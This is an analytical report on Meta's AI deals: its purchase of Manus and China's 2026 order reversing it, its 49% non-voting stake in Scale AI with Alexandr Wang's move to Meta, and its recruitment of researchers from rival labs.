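Meta's need for Manus may have been shrinking anyway. In April, Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs. Zuckerberg told investors that his product teams had previously prototyped on Meta's older models or other companies' models, and could now develop products on Meta's own. He also argued that agents improve when one company designs the infrastructure, the model and the agent together. Meta could have done this by replacing Manus's rented models with Muse Spark, or by building an agent from scratch on the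 new model.

### Which reasons fit the terms

Subscription income is the least convincing reason for the purchase. Meta reported revenue of $59.9 billion for the last quarter of 2025, so it took in Manus's yearly $125 million in less than five hours. Even with no costs, Manus's subscriptions would need 20 years at $125 million a year to repay $2.5 billion. Zuckerberg told investors that even fast-growing new products would take some time to become significant compared with advertising.

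Subscribers could still show Meta which jobs people would pay an agent to do. Meta's promise to keep the service running fits this explanation, since closing Manus would have driven those customers to competitors.

At the end of 2025 Meta had no agent comparable to Manus and was still months away from releasing Muse Spark, so a working agent was worth more to it. Zuckerberg may have insisted on finishing the deal within weeks to save time. But Genspark had built an agent nearly as good on outside models, and a few months of engineering would cost far less than $2 billion, so the software can explain why Meta wanted Manus but only a small part of the price.

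The retention pool shows that Meta also cared about the team. The team had taken the agent from an idea in October 2024 to $100 million of recurring revenue in little more than a year, and was still improving it quickly. Manus said version 1.5 cut the time for some tasks from 15 minutes to four. Yet the pool was only a sixth of the total cost in the Journal's version, or a fifth if the $2.5 billion included it. Most of the rest would go to shareholders, including the founders and investors such as Benchmark. Meta also promised that the product would continue, which it would have had less reason to do in an acqui-hire. Whatever its main purpose was, Meta needed the team to stay, because nobody else knew the software well enough to adapt it quickly.

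The chance to sell more to business customers is the motive that fits best. It explains Xiao's position under the chief operating officer, Zuckerberg's remarks in January and a price that looks high compared with Manus's own revenue. Meta earned $55 billion from advertising in the first quarter of 2026, an annual rate of $220 billion. If an agent helped advertisers enough that they spent 0.06% more, Meta would gain more revenue than Manus was earning from all its customers. A 1% increase would bring in about $2.2 billion a year, close to the reported price.

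Meta could also earn extra advertising revenue from agents it does not own, if they manage campaigns well. In the week of the April call, it introduced connectors that let advertisers link their Meta accounts to an AI agent they already use, which can then analyse and adjust their campaigns. Owning Manus would be worth billions only if Meta could make it considerably more useful to advertisers than an outside agent.

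## How China forced Meta to give Manus up

On 27 April 2026, four months after Meta bought Manus, China's National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) ordered the companies to undo the deal. The NDRC, China's planning agency, also screens foreign investment. Although Meta is American and Manus had its headquarters in Singapore, engineers in China had built its agent, a related company in Beijing still existed, and two of the founders were in China and reportedly unable to leave. These ties gave the Chinese government a legal argument for intervening and a practical way to enforce the order.

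### The move to Singapore

A Chinese disputes lawyer traces Manus's corporate history in an article for the legal directory Chambers. Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology was founded in April 2022, and its engineers developed the early version of the agent. Xiao Hong, the founder, still owned 28% of that company in early 2025. A Singapore company, Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd., was founded in about 2023 and became the agent's official developer. Press reports also mention a Cayman Islands holding company for raising money from investors.

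Most of Manus's researchers and engineers worked in China until mid-2025, when the company moved its headquarters to Singapore. It moved about 40 core technical staff and laid off the rest of its roughly 120 employees in China. It closed its Chinese-language social media accounts, blocked users in mainland China and shelved a Chinese version of the agent that it had planned with Alibaba's Qwen team. By December it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco. Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology still existed as a Chinese company.

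Manus had commercial reasons to leave China. It relied on American models that were unavailable there, and it sold mainly to customers abroad. The founders had also turned down investment from several Chinese local governments, fearing the money would attract scrutiny in Western markets.

American rules gave them another reason. Since January 2025, the US Treasury has required American investors to report certain investments in Chinese AI and other sensitive technologies. Zhou explains that lawyers often call this system "reverse CFIUS", after the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which screens foreign investment coming into the country. In May 2025, Semafor reported that the Treasury was reviewing Benchmark's April investment in Manus. Benchmark's lawyers had concluded that the rules did not apply, because Manus did not train its own foundation models and its parent was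 a Cayman Islands company.

Concern in Washington about the investment largely faded after Manus moved to Singapore. The Treasury's questions probably hastened the move, since it came so soon after them, although the founders were already keeping their distance from the Chinese state.

Meta then addressed what remained of the American objection by promising that there would be "no continuing Chinese ownership interests in Manus AI", Fortune reported. To keep that promise, Meta had to buy out the Chinese investors Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund. The promise helped Meta in Washington, but it also confirmed to officials in Beijing that an American company would own all of a business that had started there.

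### From review to prohibition

China's commerce ministry announced on 8 January 2026 that it and other government departments would examine whether the deal complied with rules on export controls, technology imports and exports, outbound investment, cross-border data transfers and cross-border mergers. The ministry did not accuse either company of breaking these rules. In February, an advisory commission to the US Congress cited press reports that the inquiry might extend to tax and movements of money, but the Chinese authorities have not publicly confirmed this, according to Chambers.

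In March the Chinese authorities summoned Xiao and his co-founder Ji to Beijing and barred them from leaving the country, according to the American law firm Shumaker. The Wall Street Journal reported instead that officials had interviewed two executives and advised them not to leave for the time being, without imposing a formal exit ban. Such advice is legally different from a ban, but few executives would ignore it when the government was reviewing the sale of their company. The commerce ministry said on 2 April that it was not aware of the matter.

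The order of 27 April was one sentence long and gave no reasons. It came from the NDRC office that runs China's security reviews of foreign investment. Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) calls the decision unexpected. Donald Trump may have been about to visit China, and the two governments were reportedly negotiating over investment in each other's economies. Geopolitechs' *NDRC's Manus Decision and China's CFIUS* notes the timing but says it was unclear whether the case would come up in those talks.

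Meta responded that the purchase had complied with the law and that it expected "an appropriate resolution".

The two sides had probably discussed the deal before the order. The review rules let a buyer consult officials, change its plan, withdraw, or accept conditions in return for approval. The lawyer writing for Chambers therefore suspects that the order followed failed negotiations, though he has no direct evidence of them.

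The timetable allowed for such talks. According to Zhou, a case can have a preliminary review of 15 working days, a general review of 30 and a special review of 60. About 70 working days passed between the ministry's announcement and the order. If the security review began in January, it was in the special stage when the order came, with several weeks left before the deadline.

### The legal basis

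The order cites no law. O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) infers from the office that issued it that the NDRC relied on the Measures for the Security Review of Foreign Investment, which took effect in January 2021. The law firm says this was the first time China had used the Measures to reverse a completed deal.

The lawyer in Chambers reconstructs the argument from these Measures and their parent laws. China's Foreign Investment Law covers investment that a foreigner makes in China "directly or indirectly", so buying a company abroad can count if it amounts to buying a business in China. Article 4 of the Measures requires a filing when the buyer gains actual control of a business in an important field, such as internet services or key technologies. Under article 9, the office must prohibit an investment if a special review finds that it affects national security.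 If the buyer has already completed the purchase, article 12 requires it to dispose of the shares or assets by a deadline and restore the situation that existed before the investment.

Meta could not appeal because Article 35 of the Foreign Investment Law makes security review decisions final and rules out both administrative reconsideration and lawsuits.

The hardest step to justify is treating a Singapore company as a business in China. The order refers to a "project", which both O'Melveny and the lawyer in Chambers take to mean that officials were looking beyond the Singapore company to the product, technology and team that had originated in China. That reading depends on the translation and may put too much weight on one word. Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) translates the phrase as "the Manus acquisition project", which suggests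 that the project was simply the purchase. The lawyer in Chambers also concedes that the order does not identify the exact legal link between Manus's Chinese origins and the review.

The commerce ministry's other rules, on exports and data, can stop a company from transferring technology or information, but O'Melveny points out that they give officials no power to reverse a change of ownership. Competition law might have allowed a reversal, but the market regulator would have needed evidence of harm to competition and had to publish its reasons. A security review was faster and required no public explanation.

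The formal penalties for ignoring an order are modest for a company like Meta. A violation goes on China's national credit record and can lead several government departments to take action together, according to CTILS's *The Compliance of the Meta-Manus Transaction*. China probably had more leverage over Manus's founders, Beijing company and Chinese shareholders, who would all have faced the consequences of defying the order. Meta would have found it hard to run Manus without Xiao and Ji.

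### The cases for and against the order

Since the NDRC gave no reasons, the fullest explanations come from lawyers and state media. Zhou, a lawyer at the Beijing firm JunHe, thinks the authorities were probably concerned that Manus had exported sensitive technology, that Meta would gain access to data connected with China, that Manus had moved to Singapore to avoid regulation, and that the sale would help the United States compete with China in AI.

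The technology argument has weaknesses. China's export control list includes AI interfaces, but Chambers explains that the entry covers only those designed specifically for Chinese and the country's minority languages. No public evidence shows that Manus's technology falls under it. Ji had also published much of his team's method, though not the code, in July 2025. The data argument also has weaknesses, because Manus had blocked mainland users and trained no foundation models. However, it may still have held some Chinese data from its earlier products or from the months before the move.

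The competitive argument does not depend on any secret technology. The lawyer in Chambers says China provides startups with inexpensive engineers, good infrastructure and cheap electricity, and he is worried by a pattern of founders using these to build a product and then moving abroad to sell it to an American giant. He describes the order as protection for the domestic AI industry and a warning to others. This is the most convincing explanation of why China intervened, but it is more an economic reason than a security one. Such a warning could also encourage founders to leave China before they have built anything.

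Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by China's state broadcaster, denied that China was stopping its AI companies from expanding overseas. Its post *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition* repeats the view that selling Manus entirely to foreigners carried significant risk. By that logic, a foreign minority stake such as Benchmark's might still be acceptable. The state magazine China Today (2026) defended security reviews as an internationally recognised way to balance economic interests and national security.

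The United States has used similar powers. In 2020 it ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, nearly three years after ByteDance bought the American app Musical.ly, which it then merged with TikTok. Congress passed a law in 2024 to force a sale, and in early 2026 a majority American-owned joint venture took over the business, leaving ByteDance with just under 20%.

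The comparison with TikTok is not entirely favourable to China. TikTok had about 170 million American users when the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously against it in January 2025, while Manus had withdrawn from the Chinese market before Meta bought it. Congress also published its reasons, and TikTok could challenge the law, whereas Meta and Manus could not challenge China's decision in court.

The American government's main objection to Manus had been that American money and expertise would strengthen a Chinese AI company, which the Treasury's rules are meant to prevent. A complete sale to Meta met that concern better than Benchmark's investment had, since it would have brought Manus under American ownership, but this also made the sale worse from China's point of view.

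Meta's legal position was reasonable, since it had bought a Singapore company with no remaining Chinese customers. But it took a risk by completing the deal so quickly. When General Electric agreed to buy Honeywell in 2000, the contract made closing conditional on the European Commission's approval. The Commission refused in July 2001, and the companies abandoned the deal before completing it. Meta completed its purchase before China had decided anything, so it had to give back a business it was already using.

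### What the unwinding could reverse

Meta began the practical separation in June. *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Meta had barred Manus and its employees from Meta's internal data systems since the start of the month. Meta's staff could no longer use the Manus agent for internal projects. In a memo, Meta told them to move existing work to its own systems and said it was "sunsetting" Manus, which meant ending its own use of the product. Manus remained available to the public.

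Shares are the easiest thing to return, because ownership can pass back through another sale. Money is harder to return because Meta's payments went to many shareholders, including venture capital funds, which normally distribute sale proceeds to their own investors. If they had already done so, Meta would have to recover its money from whoever bought Manus next.

Meta can delete its copies of Manus's code, but outsiders cannot easily check that none remain. The unwinding also cannot erase what Meta's engineers learned in the months when the teams worked together, or what Manus's employees learned about Meta's systems. The loss to Manus was probably limited, because so much of its method was already public. Meta has since released its own agent.

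The most visible attempt to return Manus to its state before the purchase was a plan to delete some customers' data. On 11 August, Manus announced in *A Note to Our Users* (2026) that it would soon be independent again and would delete everything that certain users had generated since 29 December 2025, the day Meta acquired it. Those users had until the morning of 23 August to back up their data. Manus would delete the data over the next two days, during which they could not use their accounts, and they could restore their backups from 25 August. Other users did not have to do anything.

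Users could put the same files back two days after the deletion, so its main effect was that data from the Meta period would reach the independent company only if the user chose to transfer it. Manus attributed the deletion to "regulatory requirements in specific jurisdictions" but did not name them. The requirements may have come from the Chinese order, or from privacy rules elsewhere that limited what Meta could pass to a new owner.

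### The buyback and Meta's accounts

By June, Manus's founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back, according to Stan. That was less than half of what Meta had reportedly paid, though it may have been only part of the price they had in mind. Manus's August letter does not mention a buyer or a price.

The accounts Meta published just after the order contain a few clues about how much money it had to recover. In the first quarter of 2026, Meta spent $372 million in cash on acquisitions, not counting the $2.17 billion it still owed for others. Its goodwill (what it paid for businesses beyond the value of their identifiable assets) rose by only $214 million. If Meta recorded Manus as an ordinary purchase, it must have added most of the goodwill from the deal by the end of December. The notes to the accounts mention infrastructure contracts Meta signed in April, but not Manus.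 A $2 billion purchase would have been about 0.5% of Meta's total assets.

Meta's loss depends on how much it had paid before the reversal and how much it got back. If the price was $2.5 billion and Meta had paid all of it, selling Manus for $1 billion would mean a loss of $1.5 billion, or about six days of operating profit at the rate of early 2026. But if the $2.17 billion Meta owed in March was for Manus, and the reversal cancelled that debt, Meta would have had only about $330 million to recover. Neither result would affect Meta's finances much. The lost time probably mattered more, because Meta had spent several months building on a product it could not keep.

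### Manus after Meta

On 8 October 2026 Butterfly Effect announced that it had raised more than $500 million. Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led the round, and the existing investors Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund took part, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), whose headline gives the amount in Singapore dollars. All five are Chinese companies or investment firms that focus on China. Benchmark, which had led the previous round, was not among the investors named. Meta had promised to end Chinese ownership of Manus, but the reversal of the purchase left Chinese investors with a larger role.

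Butterfly Effect did not disclose its valuation. The widely reported figure of $4 billion comes from unnamed sources who spoke to Bloomberg in September, when the terms could still change, according to 凤凰网's *消息称Manus即将完成5亿美元融资，估值40亿美元* (2026). The sources said that valuation would make Manus the most valuable Chinese startup working on AI agents. An investment of $500 million would buy 12.5% of the company if the $4 billion included the new money, or about 11% if it did not.

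A $4 billion valuation is 60% higher than the $2.5 billion that Meta reportedly paid, and 32 times Manus's revenue run rate in December 2025. Meta didn't necessarily get a bargain, because investors in a funding round buy a small part of a company, often with special rights to get their money back first, and the resulting valuation can be higher than anyone would pay for the whole. Still, Manus was evidently in good enough condition after the separation to attract a large investment.

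Manus also had more competition than when Meta bought it. China Money Network's *Manus Secures Over $500 Million Funding Post China’s Rejection of Meta’s Acquisition* (2026) reports that attention had shifted to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that quickly became popular with developers and whose creator OpenAI hired to lead its work on personal agents. Manus responded with new products, including Cue, an app that lets users set a spending budget for their agent. The company plans to hire both in China and abroad, partly reversing its 2025 withdrawal.

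### Other Chinese-founded startups

The order alarmed entrepreneurs and investors, Nikkei Asia reported the next day. Many Chinese founders, like Manus's, had moved to Singapore to raise American money and perhaps sell to an American company. Manus had gone further than most by closing its Chinese offices and cutting off Chinese users, but these steps did not prevent the order.

Lawyers soon began advising investors to plan for the risk. O'Melveny expects fewer cross-border AI deals and suggests that buyers consider approaching the NDRC before completing one. Zhou writes that investors can no longer assume they will be able to sell a strategically sensitive company to a foreign buyer. Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) emphasises that American venture capital funds now face risk from both the American and Chinese governments. These firms sell advice on such deals, so they have an interest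 in stressing the dangers, but Manus did face a review in each country within a year.

Listing on a stock market, the usual alternative to a sale, was also becoming harder. Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026) reports that China's securities regulator was becoming stricter about "red chip" structures, in which a business based in China lists its shares through a holding company abroad. Funds that invest in Chinese-founded startups need a sale or a listing to get their money back, so obstacles to both would make them less willing to invest.

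Founders still do not know how much of a connection with China is too much. The NDRC has published no test, and the lawyer in Chambers thinks that a company's research, team or control could each provide the necessary link. Manus moved after its engineers had built the agent, and a startup that left earlier would arguably be safer. The October funding round suggests that investors are still willing to back startups with links to China at high valuations, but Manus's new money came from firms with strong ties to China, which have less reason to count on a sale to an American buyer.

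## The 49% stake in Scale AI

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a San Francisco company that supplies data for training and testing AI models. That was more than five times what it spent on Manus, and Meta still owns the stake. Alexandr Wang, Scale's co-founder and chief executive, moved to Meta at the same time to lead its work on superintelligence.

### What Scale sold

Wang was a 19-year-old student when he and Lucy Guo started Scale AI in 2016. Its workers drew boxes around pedestrians and dogs in street photographs to train self-driving cars to recognise them. *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion* (O'Brien, 2025) lists General Motors and Toyota among the customers.

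Language models created a much bigger market. A model trained only on internet text learns to continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions. To improve it, a lab needs examples made by people. If a model makes mistakes about rental contracts, for example, a data company can recruit lawyers to write questions and good answers, and the lab trains the model on them. The lawyers then compare pairs of the model's answers and mark the better one in each pair. The lab trains a second model to predict their choices and uses its predictions to adjust the first, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Finally, the lawyers write new questions to test whether the model has improved.

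Scale sold all of these services, according to the encyclopedia article *Scale AI*. Scale also built AI applications for companies and governments, and its researchers helped create the Remote Labor Index, on which Manus came first.

A lab could recruit such people itself, but it might need lawyers one month and Spanish-speaking physicists the next. Scale could spread the cost of finding and checking thousands of contract workers over many customers. It claimed to serve "every leading large language model" and named Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft among its clients, and Google was also a customer. Scale could learn about its customers' plans from their orders for data, which showed the skills each lab was trying to improve. The labs could tolerate that as long as none of them owned a large part of Scale.

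Scale was growing quickly, with revenue of $870 million in 2024 and $2 billion expected in 2025, according to a Bloomberg report that Fortune (2025) cites. But Weinberg and Huang reported in *Scale AI Missed Revenue and Profit Targets Ahead of Share Sale* that results had fallen short of targets while Scale was arranging for early employees to sell shares at a valuation of about $25 billion.

### How Wang came to leave

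Zuckerberg began asking Wang for advice in April 2025, shortly after the release of Llama 4. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) summarises an October 2026 podcast in which the two men described their first conversation. Two days after the call, Wang sent a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's position. Zuckerberg remembered its main advice as relying on a small number of very talented people and being willing to start again from scratch. Meta did both that summer. The two men told this story in the same week that Meta released Muse Wonder, the first of the new lab's models that the company calls frontier-class, so success may have made their account a little more favourable.

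Wang could have left Scale for a job at Meta, since California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. But investors, including Amazon and Meta itself, had put $1 billion into Scale the year before at a valuation of $13.8 billion, and losing its founder would probably have reduced the value of their shares. Wang wrote to his staff that leaving had at first seemed "unimaginable" (Paoli, 2025, *Self-made billionaire college dropout Alexandr Wang signs $14.3 billion deal*). Meta's investment let him leave without Scale's investors and employees bearing the whole loss.

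Wang took roughly ten of Scale's 1,500 or so employees with him, according to Forbes' *Inside Scale AI’s Business After Meta’s Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026). Jason Droege, Scale's chief strategy officer and a former Uber executive, became interim chief executive. Wang stayed on the board.

### What $14.3 billion paid for

The price of a stake implies a value for the whole company:

$14.3 billion ÷ 0.49 = $29.2 billion

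This matches Scale's statement that the investment valued it at over $29 billion. The new valuation was about 34 times Scale's 2024 revenue and more than twice its 2024 valuation, but only 17% more than the $25 billion Scale was already discussing for the employee share sale.

How much of the $29.2 billion valuation reflected Scale's existing business depends on where Meta's $14.3 billion went. If Scale had kept all of it, the valuation would have included that cash, leaving $14.9 billion for the business itself, 8% more than its 2024 valuation. If all the money had gone to the existing owners, the business alone would have been valued at $29.2 billion. Scale planned to distribute some of the money to shareholders and holders of vested equity (shares or options that employees had already earned) and use the rest for growth, according to *Meta Befriends Scale AI*. The companies did not publish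 the split. A larger payout would mean that Meta paid more for the existing business and gave Scale less to grow with.

Some reports give a higher price. Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) cites sources for "around $15 billion", Palazzolo's *What Meta Gains From Scale CEO Alex Wang* gives "close to $15 billion", and Heath's *Scale's new CEO on life after the $14.5 billion Meta deal* (2026) gives $14.5 billion. None of them identifies an extra payment. Rounding could explain most of the difference, and the terms may have changed slightly between the early reports and the closing of the deal. Even a price of $15 billion would value Scale at $30.6 billion, which is consistent with the valuation of "over $29 billion". The $14.3 billion figure is the best to use because it appears in Scale's own account of the deal.

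### Why Meta stopped at 49%

Meta bought a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI. According to a CNBC report cited in The Decoder's *Meta invests $14B in Scale AI, acquires 49% stake* (2025), Meta chose this structure to avoid the regulatory risk of a full takeover.

Under the US Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, a company buying more than $126.4 million of voting shares in 2025 usually had to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, then wait 30 days before completing the purchase. The wait could last many months if officials asked for more information. Non-voting shares, like those Meta bought, were exempt whatever they cost. Meta could therefore complete its investment at once, and Wang was leading the new division by the end of the month.

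The exemption is only from giving notice. The Clayton Act still prohibits share purchases that may substantially reduce competition, and officials can investigate a deal that nobody had to report. Scale supplied Meta's main competitors, so a government lawyer could have argued that Meta might raise the prices they paid, give them worse service or learn what they were working on. Meta could have answered that its shares carried no votes, so it had no power to make Scale do any of this.

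Meta could have bought 60% of Scale in non-voting shares without reporting it, so the law on notification does not explain why it bought 49%. A minority stake had other advantages. Scale could still call itself an independent company, which it needed to do to keep its customers. A majority share of the profits and losses might also have required Meta to include Scale's results in its own accounts.

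Meta had a particular reason to be careful in June 2025 because it was awaiting a ruling in an antitrust case. The FTC had sued it in December 2020, arguing that it had kept an illegal monopoly in social networking by buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. The agency had examined the Instagram purchase at the time and let it go ahead, but it now wanted a court to make Meta sell both apps. The trial ended in late May 2025, about two weeks before the Scale deal. Taking over a company that worked for all of Meta's main AI rivals would have given the FTC a new example of the behaviour alleged in its lawsuit.

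Meta won the case on 18 November 2025. Judge James Boasberg ruled that the FTC had to show that Meta held a monopoly at the time of the case, not just in the past, and had failed to do so. He found that Meta now competed with TikTok and YouTube for people's time. The FTC appealed in January 2026. Just under six weeks after the ruling, Meta agreed to buy all of Manus. The victory may have made Meta bolder, but a complete takeover of Manus also carried less antitrust risk than one of Scale, because Manus was much smaller and did not supply other labs.

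Regulators have noticed that technology companies can obtain a startup's leaders without buying the startup. Microsoft did so in 2024, when it hired most of the staff of the chatbot company Inflection and licensed its technology. That September, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that the arrangement counted as a merger it could investigate, but cleared it because it did not threaten competition. In January 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told Bloomberg that his agency would check whether companies were using such deals, known as acqui-hires, to escape merger review. Future buyers can't rely on structuring a deal this way to avoid regulators, though doing so can still save time.

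Meta also had a senior executive on Scale's board, which made its 49% stake less passive than it looks. By July 2026 Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, was the board's chairman, according to Scale AI (2026). Meta has no vote on who runs Scale, but the board Wang leads appointed the company's new chief executive. As a director, he must act in Scale's interests and not Meta's. A competing lab would have to trust him to keep the two jobs separate before sending Scale its data.

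### What happened to Scale

Google and OpenAI said soon after the deal that they would look for other suppliers. Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, had planned to pay it about $200 million in 2025, nearly a quarter of Scale's revenue the year before. OpenAI's departure is weaker evidence that the deal hurt Scale, because OpenAI said it had already been reducing its work with the company.

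A month later, Scale laid off about 200 employees (14% of its workforce) and 500 contractors, according to *Scale AI Lays Off Hundreds After $14.3B Meta Investment* (Jackson, 2025). In a memo that GovTech quotes, Droege told staff that "we ramped up our GenAI capacity too quickly over the past year", which had produced too many layers of management. He reorganised the generative AI division from 16 groups into five, covering code, languages, experts, experimental work and audio. Droege did not blame Meta, and he had an obvious reason to play down the lost customers, but the missed targets before the deal suggest that Scale would have had to cut costs anyway.

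Droege shifted investment from data labelling towards applications, where Scale helps organisations build AI tools for their own work. Customers for these included Cisco, Paramount and the accounting firm Ernst & Young. The US Defense Department signed a $99 million contract with Scale in August 2025 and another for $100 million in September, according to a CNBC article reposted by Newsio (2025). Scale's finance chief, Dennis Cinelli, said in the same article that both the data and applications businesses were growing.

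Scale's reported revenue for 2025 was about half the $2 billion it had expected before Meta invested. The company told Forbes that it took in just under $1 billion, compared with $870 million in 2024. That would be growth of up to 15%, and would support Heath's description of 2025 as the best year in the company's history. But a Scale spokesperson had told CNBC that revenue in 2024 was already close to $1 billion, and if that was right, the company hardly grew. Both 2024 figures came from Scale, and because it is a private company, outsiders can't check which is correct.

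The deal with Meta probably caused only part of the shortfall. Rival data companies such as Surge AI and Mercor were competing for the same work before the deal, and they would have taken some of Scale's business even if Wang had stayed. The deal made this easier because some customers wanted a supplier without ties to Meta.

In August 2026 Francis deSouza, formerly chief operating officer of Google Cloud, became Scale's permanent chief executive. Scale expected its applications business to overtake its data business within 18 months, according to Axios' *Scale AI taps former Google Cloud executive as new CEO* (2026). It had also added the oil company BP and the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, as customers. In early December it hired a new finance chief, Paul Vogel, who said it was too early to discuss selling shares to the public, according to Estrada's *Meta-backed Scale AI hires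 former Spotify CFO Paul Vogel* (2026).

That same week Scale laid off dozens of people from its frontier data team, which works with the leading AI labs. *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026), citing Business Insider, names OpenAI and Google among those labs, so at least some of the work that customers paused in 2025 may have returned. Scale said it was still investing in this business and was reorganising the team to meet customers' current needs. In mid-2026 it had about 1,300 full-time employees and was aiming for more than $1 billion in revenue that year. Scale had survived the deal, but it was growing more slowly and turning away from the work Meta had invested in.

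### A data supplier

Meta did not need to buy nearly half of Scale to get its data. It was already one of Scale's biggest customers, and could have signed a larger contract for far less than $14.3 billion. With the deal, the companies said they would greatly expand their work together, and *Meta Befriends Scale AI* describes Meta as getting priority access to Scale's data operations. Such priority is useful when good data workers are scarce, but less so if other suppliers can offer comparable ones, and the labs that left Scale seem to have found replacement suppliers quickly.

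TechCrunch reported in August 2025 that some researchers in Wang's TBD Lab considered Scale's data low quality and preferred to work with Surge and Mercor, both of which the lab was already using. Meta denied that there was a quality problem. The lab's use of these competitors shows that Scale was not Meta's exclusive source, even with Scale's founder in charge, but it doesn't prove dissatisfaction, because large labs normally use several data companies.

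Doubts about the quality of Scale's work predated the deal. In June 2025 Inc. magazine, citing internal documents, reported that unqualified workers had flooded one of Scale's projects for Google with poor submissions in 2023 and 2024. Scale said the article was full of inaccuracies. The trouble may have arisen because Scale had built its business on large numbers of inexpensive workers doing tasks they could learn in minutes, such as outlining pedestrians, while work on newer models required fewer people with more specialised knowledge, such as the expertise to check a proof or a legal argument.

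By June 2026 Meta was also having its own engineers label data. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) describes open anger in a unit of 6,500 people, some of whom had been highly regarded engineers before managers drafted them for the work. Meta may have wanted examples from people who knew its systems, which no outside supplier could provide. But if Meta had secured everything it needed from Scale, it would have had less reason to give expensive programmers this job. Meta was still a customer of Scale in December 2026, so the supply was worth something, but probably only a small part of what Meta paid.

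### An investment

Meta could also, in principle, sell the stake. No later sale of shares has shown what it is worth. Estrada gives $29 billion as Scale's latest confirmed valuation, but that figure comes from Meta's own purchase and is weak evidence of what anyone else would pay. A buyer would probably want a discount because the shares carry no votes, and another because Scale had missed its forecast by half.

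Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its report for the quarter to 31 March 2026, lists $28.4 billion of shares in companies that have no stock market price, but the note on these investments does not name Scale. Meta records some of these holdings, which cost it $20.2 billion, under an accounting rule called the measurement alternative. This rule keeps shares at cost unless someone trades similar shares in the same company at a different price, or there are signs that the investment has lost value. If the holdings under this rule include Scale, it accounts for about 70% of their cost.

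Meta recorded an unrealised loss of $1.08 billion on equity investments in that quarter. It did not say which investments lost value, and the total may include publicly traded shares. Even if the whole loss had come from Scale, it would have been less than 8% of what Meta paid for its stake. The recorded value of Meta's holdings without a market price rose by $886 million over the quarter, and new purchases explain only $544 million of this. Meta is therefore unlikely to have written Scale down by a very large amount that quarter, though gains on other companies could have hidden a smaller write-down.

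Meta has not written down the stake, but this is weak evidence that the stake has kept its value. Scale has not announced a new, lower share price that would force Meta to change the stake's recorded value, and Meta's managers have some discretion in judging whether Scale's slower growth is a sign of lost value.

### A leader

The rest of what Meta got in the deal was Wang and about ten colleagues. Meta did not put a price on him, but subtracting the value of the shares from what it paid gives a rough one. The table does this for three estimates of Scale's total value and ignores any of Meta's cash that stayed in the company.

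| Estimate of Scale's value | Meta's 49% | Left over for Wang, his colleagues and better access to data |
|---|---|---|
| $29.2 billion (implied by the deal) | $14.3 billion | nothing |
| $25 billion (planned employee share sale) | $12.3 billion | $2 billion |
| $13.8 billion (2024 funding round) | $6.8 billion | $7.5 billion |

The first row is hard to believe because it assumes Meta paid nothing for Wang, and because his departure and the loss of customers made Scale less valuable to everyone else. The second is plausible for the day before the deal. The third looks closer to what Meta ended up with after Scale's disappointing 2025. Any cash that Scale kept would raise the value of its shares and lower the implied price of Wang. Palazzolo treated the whole transaction as an acqui-hire, which seems right about Meta's purpose, although Scale continued to operate.

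Whether one executive can be worth billions of dollars depends on what he is in charge of. Meta expected to spend $130 billion to $145 billion on servers, buildings and other capital assets in 2026, about ten times its entire investment in Scale. If Wang's team used the computing power moderately better than another team would have, Meta could recover several billion dollars. Wang said that Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, repeatedly took him aside at the end of 2025 to tell him that a bad model would be "very, very bad in financial terms".

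Wang had run a company that worked with nearly every important lab, so he knew which kinds of data they were buying and many of the people who used it. Zuckerberg also wanted someone who could persuade top researchers to leave those labs, and Wang helped him recruit them. But Wang had never directed the training of a leading model. LeCun, who reported to him for several months before leaving Meta, told the Financial Times that Wang learned fast but had no experience of doing research. LeCun was not a neutral judge, but Wang's career supports his claim about research experience.

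Meta could perhaps have found a more experienced research leader without investing in a company. Zuckerberg had tried and failed to buy Safe Superintelligence, whose founder, Ilya Sutskever, had that experience. Wang was available, he had impressed Zuckerberg for years, and the structure of the deal let him start within weeks. But if Wang resigned, Meta would still own 49% of a data company it could not control, and would need someone else to lead the researchers he had helped to recruit.

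## The hiring of individual researchers

Meta recruited most of its new researchers one at a time, without investing in the companies they worked for. In the summer of 2025 it hired more than 50 from rival labs and reportedly offered a few of them packages worth $100 million or more. It also hired leaders from companies that had refused to sell to it.

### Zuckerberg's approaches and the first eleven hires

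Zuckerberg chose the people he invited to his homes from a personal list of researchers, infrastructure engineers and entrepreneurs, according to Engadget's *Meta is reportedly forming an 'AI Superintelligence' team*. He often made the first contact himself, with an email or WhatsApp message that mentioned the person's work and asked for 15 minutes to talk. The Hans India's *Inside Mark Zuckerberg’s Bold AI Talent Hunt*, citing Bloomberg, reports that dozens of researchers at Google alone received such a message. One recipient thought it was a hoax and did not reply for several days.

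On these calls Zuckerberg promised ambitious research, a good deal of independence and access to Meta's computing power. He later said having "the most compute per researcher" helped to attract the best people, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Why AI superathletes could be winning $100 million bonuses in Silicon Valley* (2025). This mattered because researchers need chips to test their ideas, and a smaller lab may not have enough for everyone.

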